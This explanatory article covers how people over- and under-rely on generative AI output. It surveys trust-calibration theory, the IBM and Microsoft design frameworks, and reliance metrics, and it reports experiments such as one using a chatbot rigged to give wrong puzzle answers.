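# Appropriate trust and overreliance in generative AI tools for tasks, images and music

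## What does it mean to rely on generative AI too much or too little?

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code, images or music in response to a user's request. Some of the output is wrong or poor, so users have to decide what to accept. *Overreliance* means accepting output that is wrong or unfit for the purpose. *Underreliance* means rejecting or redoing output that is correct or good enough. Designers of these tools aim for *appropriate reliance*, in which people accept good output and reject bad output. To encourage this, they use interface features such as links to sources, signs of uncertainty, deliberate pauses and controls over the output.

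A healthcare report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province looks like a case of overreliance. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described how the report, on a shortage of nurses and doctors, cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. AI allegedly generated the material. If so, nobody removed the invented references before the client got the report. The Irish Times, in *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026), found a similar lapse at a rival firm. PwC's reports, published to win consulting work in the Middle East, contained hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model has made up.

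Underreliance rarely makes the news, so this example is invented. A programmer asks a coding assistant why a web page crashes, and the assistant proposes a two-line fix that would work. The programmer lost an hour to a bad suggestion the week before, so she deletes this one. She spends the afternoon writing a longer fix that does the same job, and nobody complains because nothing breaks.

Records of AI failures capture overreliance more than underreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms. They found that overreliance incidents increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. They also mention the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases. A count of incidents can include a case like that,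 but it will miss the afternoon a programmer loses by relying on AI too little.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behavior

Engineers saw people rely on machines too much and too little long before chatbots existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits of automation. The paper's subtitle is "Designing for appropriate reliance", a goal that later researchers applied to AI.

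Much of Lee and See's paper distinguishes trust from reliance. Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and even the risky situation itself. Lee and See define *trust* as a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Reliance* is what the person then does, such as acting on the system's output or keeping it.

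To connect trust with reliance, Lee and See borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who are confident in their own skill and think little of the machine's also tend to do the job by hand. But people may rely on a tool for reasons other than trust. Ibrahim and colleagues include saving time and reducing workload among these, so a tired user may well paste in an answer she half doubts. A survey in which people report less trust in a tool therefore does not show that they would accept fewer of its mistakes.

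*Calibration* is the match between how much a user trusts a tool and how reliable the tool is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when trust falls short of them. They also say that trust has good resolution if it changes a fair amount when the system's capability changes, and specificity if it applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole machine. Specificity probably matters more for a chatbot than it did for a paper mill. The same chatbot can correct grammar very well and get legal citations badly wrong, so a single level of trust will be too low for the grammar or too high for the citations.

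*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a recent psychological study, distinguishes good calibration from heavy use, which is easily mistaken for it. According to the study, users can rely on a system a great deal even when their trust in it is badly calibrated, and researchers need independent evidence of how well the system performs to assess calibration directly. Asking users whether their trust feels about right gives only their opinion.

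Lee and See therefore advised developers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They even suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice, because its users could understand it and so would know when not to rely on it.

### Four outcomes, and where they stop fitting

Leaving attitudes aside, a single decision about a single output can end in four ways.

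| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is incorrect | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Liao's 2025 lecture slides, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, use the term "appropriate non-reliance" for what other researchers call "correct self-reliance".

The grid suits a system that gives one checkable answer, such as a diagnosis or a yes or no, but it suits generated work less well. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, March 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, points out that most if not all studies of appropriate reliance assume that someone knows beforehand which outputs are correct and that each output is either fully right or fully wrong.

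When a chatbot's summary of a contract gets nine clauses right and the tenth wrong, a user who keeps the nine and rewrites the tenth has accepted only part of the summary. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people may rely on a word, a sentence or the general direction of a text, and that the degree of reliance may vary within one answer. In their example, a model recommends one of two options and gives its reasons. The user finds the reasons convincing but picks the other option, which makes it hard to say whether the user relied on the model.

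Most work with these tools also runs over several turns, so there is no clear moment when the user decides whether to accept the output. The same request can produce a different result each time, which *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) calls generative variability. Rejecting a draft often just means generating another. A user who deletes every sentence of a draft may still keep its outline, in which case the model has shaped the final text.

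Some tasks, such as designing a logo, writing a wedding speech or advising on a job offer, have no single correct answer. Liao allows for this by calling output "good" or "bad" instead of correct or incorrect, which seems right, though someone still has to define "good". Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in the output, such as a bug in code, from mismatches between what the user wanted, what the user typed and how the model interpreted it. Better models might remove the flaws, but the mismatches would remain, and the user should still reject a flawless picture of the wrong scene.

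Researchers have proposed several revised definitions. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users get the outcome they wanted. Users overrely if they rely on the model and don't get that outcome, and underrely if they miss an outcome they could have got only by relying on the model. This works for poems and career advice. But it doesn't count the programmer with the two-line fix as overrelying, because she ended up with working code. Her wasted afternoon matters under this definition only if saving time was part of her goal.

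Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the user's strategy instead of the result, an idea that Passi and colleagues take up. Suppose a person gets 60% of some kind of decision right and an AI system gets 99.999% right. Over 100,000 decisions, someone who always accepts the system's answer will make about one mistake, and someone who always decides alone will make about 40,000. Accepting the one wrong answer is inappropriate reliance if judged by the result, but appropriate if judged by strategy, because the user had every reason to expect the system to do better. This standard is hard to apply to text and image generators because hardly anyone using them has two such percentages to compare, and a tool's accuracy may change a good deal from one task to the next.

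Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) raise a different complaint in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. The grid gives the same score to a user who accepts a correct answer after looking at the evidence and a user who accepts it because something in the interface encouraged deference. Only the first user has a decent chance of catching the next wrong answer. Karnatak and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a tool gives its user adequate grounds to rely on an output, check it, contest it or hold back. They offer this standard as a principle, without a scale for scoring it.

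The simple grid still works for factual questions and for code that comes with tests. For other uses, anyone who claims overreliance needs to say what the user was trying to get.

### Optimization use and exploration use

People use the same tool for different purposes, and Weisz and colleagues at IBM distinguish two. In *optimization use*, a person wants one output that meets set criteria, such as a function that performs a certain operation, a molecule with certain properties, or an image of a particular character. In *exploration use*, the person is looking for ideas or possibilities, and the output is only a means of finding them. Brainstorming is exploration use, as is generating examples to learn about programming or medicine.

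The IBM team found that many applications support both purposes. This was partly why it dropped the separate design principles it had first written for each purpose. The advice under them also overlapped with the rest of its guidance. People also switch between purposes during a task. In an earlier study by members of the same team, software engineers who used a generator to translate code between programming languages also used it to improve their own knowledge of programming.

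What counts as a mistake depends on whether someone is using generative AI for optimization or exploration. Accepting a bad output is a mistake in optimization, and Weisz and colleagues at IBM see trust and reliance as most closely tied to this purpose, especially when the stakes are high. In exploration, an architect who generates twenty facades and builds none of them has not underrelied on the tool, and even a garbled facade may give her an idea. Weisz and colleagues therefore suggest that reliance may matter less in exploration, but they warn that users should still watch for bias and for groups of people the output leaves out.

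People can rely too much on a generator when looking for ideas, by stopping at the first ones it offers. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people used a language model as a ghostwriter for advertisements. The model's first versions strongly influenced them, and the advertisements were less diverse. Each advertisement could have been acceptable on its own, so the loss of diversity is visible only when someone compares the whole set.

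### Two frameworks for designers

Much of the discussion about what an interface should do draws on two sets of advice. The older one comes from Weisz and colleagues at IBM, whose January 2024 paper sets out six principles for generative AI applications, each with four strategies. One principle is "Design for Appropriate Trust & Reliance", and they illustrate its strategies with products of the time.

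The first strategy is to explain what the system can and cannot do, so that users start with a fair idea of its reliability. ChatGPT's introduction screen listed capabilities next to limitations, and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) carried a notice that it might display inaccurate information.

Designers should also provide rationales for outputs, by showing the model's reasoning or identifying source material. Bard listed sources for its answers, which let readers check particular claims. For pictures, the IBM team points to Adobe, which disclosed the kinds of images it had used to train its Generative Fill feature. That disclosure gives users little help in judging whether a particular picture is any good.

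Another approach is to add friction, which slows users down at an important decision so that they review the output. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes users think before they can accept. An interface might show several options, highlight the uncertain parts, or require users to write or decide something themselves before they see the AI's version. The team's example is Bard, which displays multiple drafts.

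The remaining strategy is to make the AI's role clear, such as a tool, partner or coach, because the role sets expectations about how much the system will do unasked. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had the tagline "Your AI pair programmer". Copilot put suggestions directly into the editor, but the programmer chose whether to accept or dismiss each one with a keystroke. The team also cautions that human names, avatars and animated typing bubbles can mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a person.

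The principle is meant to help users decide when they should *or should not* rely on output, but its method is to teach them to be skeptical, and the strategy on friction mentions only overreliance. None of the four strategies explicitly addresses underreliance. A designer who followed them eagerly could end up with users who check everything and reject good output, which Lee and See would also have counted as a failure.

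Microsoft developed its advice through a series of reports, starting with reviews of the literature on overreliance in June 2022 and of newer work on generative AI in March 2024. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) then derived three goals from the barriers to appropriate reliance that the researchers had seen across multiple studies. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) built those goals into a procedure for product teams.

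The online version of Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* directs teams to begin by estimating the risk of overreliance. A team first considers what kinds of mistakes the system makes, how often, and how hard they are to notice. Rare mistakes are not necessarily safer, since users may find them harder to detect. The team then considers what happens when someone accepts a mistake. Microsoft recommends imagining the resulting headline, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data". The team also considers who the users are, because the risk is greater for people with little knowledge of AI, little expertise in the subject or high general trust in AI.

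The team then works toward the three goals for the user's experience. It should help users form realistic mental models of what the system does and what kinds of mistakes it makes. It should signal to users when to verify the output, through expressions of uncertainty, confirmation dialogues or critiques. And it should make verification easier, for example with sources that users can find and follow without much effort.

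IBM's strategies and Microsoft's goals overlap in much of their content. Explaining the AI's capabilities and limits helps users form realistic mental models, friction can prompt them to verify output, and source lists help them do so. Microsoft includes the AI's role among the things users need to understand. The two differ more in scope than in content. Weisz and colleagues meant their principles for text, code, images and music, and expect designers to apply them with judgment because they are "not hard rules". Microsoft limits its framework to content that draws on a reliable data source, such as a specialist database or web search results. A song or an illustration usually has no such source, so Microsoft's framework gives designers of music or image tools less help with checking output.

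Both frameworks offer advice to designers, but neither provides evidence that the features work. The IBM team tested whether designers found its principles clear, relevant and useful, including on commercial tools, but did not measure whether users caught more errors or kept more good output. Microsoft describes overreliance as an unsolved problem and warns that many remedies can backfire. For example, even incorrect explanations can increase trust, and people can trust an answer more just because it includes sources. Microsoft tells product teams to test each verification aid on users and record their accuracy, time taken and satisfaction.

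## How is reliance measured?

Most experiments on reliance use questions with known answers. An AI system gets some of them right and some wrong, and the researchers count which of its answers people accept. Liao writes the two basic measures as probabilities, which amount to these fractions:

overreliance = incorrect outputs accepted ÷ all incorrect outputs

underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

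The overreliance rate can be high even when users accept few wrong answers. If a system gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong and a user accepts 9 of those 10, overreliance is 90%, although fewer than 1% of all the answers misled the user. Neither fraction measures the quality of the finished work, which also depends on how well people do after they reject an answer.

### Lower overreliance can come with worse results

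Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly. When she rejects an answer, she works out her own and is right half the time. She accepts 76 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. She rejects the other 8, gets 4 of those right herself, and ends up with 80 right answers. Accepting every answer would also have given her 80, so checking did not improve her score.

The designers then add a general warning that the assistant makes mistakes. The user grows more suspicious of every answer and accepts only 60 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 80% to 50%, but she now has to answer 30 questions on her own and gets 15 of them right, for a total of 75. With a different feature, one that marks doubtful answers fairly accurately, she accepts 74 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. She gets 9 of the remaining 18 right, for a total of 83.

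| | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right in the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| General warning | 60 | 10 | 50% | 25% | 75 |
| Marks on doubtful answers | 74 | 8 | 40% | 7.5% | 83 |

On average, she loses half a right answer for each correct answer she rejects and gains half for each wrong one she rejects. With the warning, she rejects 16 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones, so she loses 8 right answers and gains 3. With the marks, she rejects 2 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones, so she loses 1 and gains 4.

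The result also depends on her skill. If she were right 80% of the time on her own, the same warning would raise her total from about 82 to 84. The warning helps only if she is right more than about 73% of the time on her own. A warning that harms beginners may therefore help experts, and designers who tested only one group would be misled about the other.

Experiments have shown the same trade-off. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people at first accepted about half of an AI's suggestions without trying to solve the problem themselves. Two bonus schemes cut that share to 13% and 20%. As intended, people relied on the AI less where humans outperform it, but they also relied on it less where it outperforms humans. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate lowered overreliance but raised underreliance.

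Some researchers combine the two errors into one score, the share of all decisions in which people accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one. That score would rank the three versions of the assistant correctly, at 80%, 70% and 86%. But when a tool is right more than half the time, anything that makes people agree with it more tends to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore splits the score by whether the advice was correct. Adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

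### Recording the user's own first answer

A doctor who accepts a correct AI diagnosis may have already reached the same diagnosis herself, in which case it's hard to say that she relied on the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) add in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when a final decision is wrong, it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led the person to it or the person would have got it wrong alone.

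Researchers tell these cases apart with a procedure borrowed from the study of human advice, the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

For numerical answers, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, give a formula called weight of advice:

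weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a job will take 40 hours, gets an estimate of 60 from the AI and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 hours towards the AI's estimate, so their weight of advice is 0.75. Both measures show how much the advice influenced the person, but not whether that influence was warranted.

Schemmer and colleagues add correctness, with one measure for each kind of mistake:

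relative AI reliance = times the user switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the AI was correct

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ times the user was correct at first and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who scores 1 on both has relied on the AI exactly when it helped. Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start don't count, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

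Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them.

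Without the highlighted words, relative self-reliance was about 72%, so people mostly kept their own answers when the AI was wrong. But relative AI reliance was only about 30%, meaning that people who had made a mistake stuck to it about 70% of the time when the AI had the right answer. The main problem was underreliance, which a study that counted only how often people accepted the AI's errors would have missed. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance to about 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and barely changed relative self-reliance.

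*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them had people decide in two or more steps. Studies can still report different rates of overreliance for the same behavior because they differ in what they count. For example, when a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the basic formula counts an accepted error, but Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out.

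Asking participants for their own answer first may also change the behavior under study. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends the practice by arguing that people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage, which can artificially raise overreliance. That seems fair for a student who tries a problem before asking a chatbot. But many people ask for an email or a summary without attempting it first, and for them an experiment that shows the advice immediately is more realistic. Weisz and colleagues also recommend that designers have people decide before seeing the AI's version, as one of several cognitive forcing functions, so an experiment that requires this step already includes a remedy for overreliance.

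### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they rely on it too little. Yet researchers looking for the cause tend to find people accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this contradiction to a definition of reliance that mixes two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and they may also follow it a sensible number of times but on the wrong questions.

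One measure defines the reliance level as how often a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. It compares real people with an imaginary ideal chooser, who sees the same information and makes the best possible use of it. Overreliance means following the AI more often than the ideal chooser would. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't by itself count as overreliance, so the definition is close to Fok and Weld's idea of judging a user's strategy.

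The calculation needs four scores:

- the baseline, from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever does better
- the benchmark, from the ideal chooser
- the constrained benchmark, from an ideal chooser who must follow the AI exactly as often as real people do
- the actual score of real people

With these, the two losses are:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

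discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In an invented example, people disagree with an AI on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 60 and the people on 40. Always following the AI would score 60, which is the baseline. The benchmark is 100 if the available information is enough to pick the right side every time. The people follow the AI 70 times, and it is right in 48 of those cases. They keep their own answer 30 times and are right in 18, so they score 66. An ideal chooser who had to follow the AI 70 times would take all 60 of its right answers and 10 wrong ones, and would score 90. Both losses are divided by the 40 points between the baseline and the benchmark. The reliance loss is the gap between 100 and 90, so it is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The discrimination loss is the gap between 90 and 66, so it is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. These people follow the AI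 too often, but most of their loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did rely on it more than the ideal chooser would, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. If so, they needed some sign of which answers to doubt, and telling them the AI's overall accuracy would not have helped much.

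A second reanalysis is relevant to the worry about first answers. It used an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right amount of reliance (a lower reliance loss) than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. They were no better at spotting bad advice, and their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

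The method requires the person's own answer and a final choice between that answer and the AI's, so it does not work when a user rewrites half of a draft. The ideal chooser's score is also hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, so Guo and colleagues have to give upper and lower bounds for it.

### Bidding to use a tool

The measures described so far start after the AI has answered, but people also decide whether to use a tool at all. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this decision by asking participants to bid money. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts and saw which attempts failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each one it got right.

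The bids followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists use to measure how much a person values something. The computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and gets to use the tool. Otherwise, the participant pays nothing and can't use it.

Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what a turn is worth to you. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should value a turn at 30 cents. If she bids 40 cents, she may have to pay 35 cents for a turn worth 30 to her. If she bids 20 cents, she may miss the chance to buy one for 25.

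Bids measure reliance on a sliding scale instead of as a yes or no, which suits generators because nobody has to classify partly good output as accepted or rejected. Participants who had seen more errors bid less, as one would expect. But a bid also reflects a person's willingness to take risks and her confidence in the prompts she has to write. It doesn't show whether she would notice a faulty diagram once she had it.

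### Comparing the user's text with the AI's

For open-ended writing, researchers can measure how much of the AI's text ends up in the user's. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and comparing the two texts' meaning by sentence and by paragraph. For pictures, design researchers make a related comparison with a design fixation score, which measures how closely a design follows an example its maker has seen.

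Welzel and Vincent (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026) tested four measures of text similarity. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two responses to it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words the two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined. "The nurse checked the chart" and "the nurse read the chart" share three of five different words, which gives 0.6. The other three measures compare grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment (whether passages are positive, negative or neutral).

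Two people who write about the same story will produce similar texts anyway, so similarity to an AI suggestion is not always a sign of borrowing. Welzel and Vincent therefore compared the suggestion with responses from people who had never seen it, as well as from those who had. Similarity in meaning was 0.676 with AI help and 0.642 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Word overlap was 0.108 with help and 0.093 without, and the scores for structure and sentiment were also higher with help. The effects were small, and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory.

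Most of the increase came from an analytical task, in which the AI supplied a complete answer. In the creative task, it supplied only key points and a structure, and only sentiment moved significantly closer to the AI's. Welzel and Vincent attribute this difference to the form of the help. They may be right, but the type of task also changed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

None of this shows that anyone relied on the AI wrongly. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so a participant who copied one word for word would have copied something sound. Welzel and Vincent accordingly call what they measured "adoption" and keep "overreliance" for cases where someone has shown harm. They worry about adoption when writers don't realize how much the AI has shaped their text, when the task is meant to draw out original thinking, or when the text misrepresents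 the writer's views. To find out, researchers would also have to measure things like correctness, writing quality or learning. (The pair also built an editor that shows writers their similarity scores as they work.)

The similarity between a person's text and the AI's output can overstate or understate reliance. A scientist who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of her own paragraph ends up with text almost identical to the AI's, though every idea is hers. A student who does none of the thinking, but takes the AI's whole argument and rewrites each sentence, may score low on word overlap.

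Even a clear measure of how much someone borrowed from a model doesn't settle who decides whether the borrowing was appropriate. Liao's example is a cover letter written by a language model. The applicant may want it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be accurate and transparent, and competing applicants care about fairness. They could all agree on how much of the letter came from the model and still disagree about whether the applicant relied on it too much.

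Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording signs that users check answers, such as opening the sources or asking follow-up questions. They advise measuring outcomes after a suitable delay, which may be days or weeks for advice or planning.

### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behavior

Asking people whether they trust a tool is much easier than tracking what they do with it. Researchers typically have people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings of things such as trust, confidence and usefulness alongside objective measures. The reviewers conclude that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For instance, a person may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with her.

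Behavior can also change while trust stays the same. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting made people more willing to switch to correct advice, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. With only a questionnaire, researchers would probably have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

People's ratings of their own reliance partly reflect their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. It doesn't show whether they followed the right advice.

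A questionnaire would also miss reliance without trust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases sentences on it, either because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

Researchers who study calibration still need questionnaires to measure how much people trust a tool. The ratings may also help explain why someone ignored a tool that would have helped. Behavioral measures have gaps too. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for generative AI as "highly underexplored", and they found that 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance as such, while only 8 measured underreliance.

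## Why do people accept wrong output?

Some people accept wrong output because they overestimate how often the tool is right. Others know it makes mistakes but don't think checking is worth the effort, or they check and miss the error. The remedy depends on the reason. For example, a lawyer who believes that a chatbot never invents court cases needs to learn that it does, while one who already knows this but has forty cases to look up before morning needs a faster way to look them up.

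### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong on purpose

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Their three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses fixed in advance, included 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

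In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone. Another 238 could also consult ChatGPT in a window within the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, a loss of just over 14 points (the paper's summary gives 15). That loss understates the harm to people who consulted the chatbot, because participants didn't open the chat for nearly half of the puzzles. If they did as well on those puzzles as the people working alone, consulting the chatbot when it was wrong cut their accuracy from about 46% to about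 19%.

In the paper's first experiment, people who asked the chatbot about a puzzle followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time. In another 19.7% of cases where the chatbot was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

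Neither figure is a rate for everyday use. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot give wrong answers about half the time, and they chose the wrong answers that people are most likely to give on their own. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer would probably have given the same one without help. The experiments did not record what participants would have answered before seeing the chatbot's answer, so there is no way to tell these people from the ones it misled. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the 80%.

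Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Their data show which answers people gave but not how hard they thought about them, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered.

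Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more likely to be correct.

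### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. In both experiments, everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
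|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(In the first two rows, the figures for a correct and a wrong chatbot cover only people who used it at least twice.)

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but among those who asked the chatbot for advice, it hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). People with a time limit who used a chatbot that gave correct answers did much better than people working alone without a limit.

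Payment and feedback had a larger effect on reliance. People rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and accepted 92.2% of correct ones, up from 87.6%. The bonus schemes in *When Thinking Pays Off* had made people rely less on both good and bad suggestions, whereas these participants became better at telling them apart. Feedback may explain the difference, because it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, but the experiment always combined it with payment. Outside a laboratory, few people find out immediately whether an answer was right.

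Even so, a wrong chatbot lowered people's scores at least as much with payment and feedback as without them. People with payment and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone but only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. Without payment and feedback, the gap was about 12 points. Payment and feedback raised scores in every condition, including when people worked alone, but people still did worse with a wrong chatbot than without one.

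### Fewer people admit that they don't know

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer, unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, who had to answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used got nearly all of them wrong.

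In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer always appeared on the screen, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered far more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI must therefore have led some people to abandon correct answers, as well as leading others to answer when they would have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with nothing at stake averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

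Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, people under these rules declined 39% of the questions without AI and 7% with it. They answered 27% of all questions correctly without AI and 14% with it. By these figures, they lost an average of less than a cent per question without AI and about 6.5 cents with it.

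The stakes made people more careful. When they could choose whether to ask the AI, they consulted it on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and in the last experiment the share of correct answers with AI doubled from 7% to 14%. But participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films had some reason to believe it. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

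### When checking is worth the effort

Checking every output would catch more errors, but it takes time, and most outputs may be fine. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a shop owner uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and each wrong reply costs her $50 in refunds. Checking a reply takes five minutes, which she values at $2.50, and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of replies are wrong, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 = $4.00 on average, so it is worth her time. If only 2% are wrong, it saves $0.80, and she is better off sending the reply unread. She breaks even on checking when 6.25% of replies are wrong.

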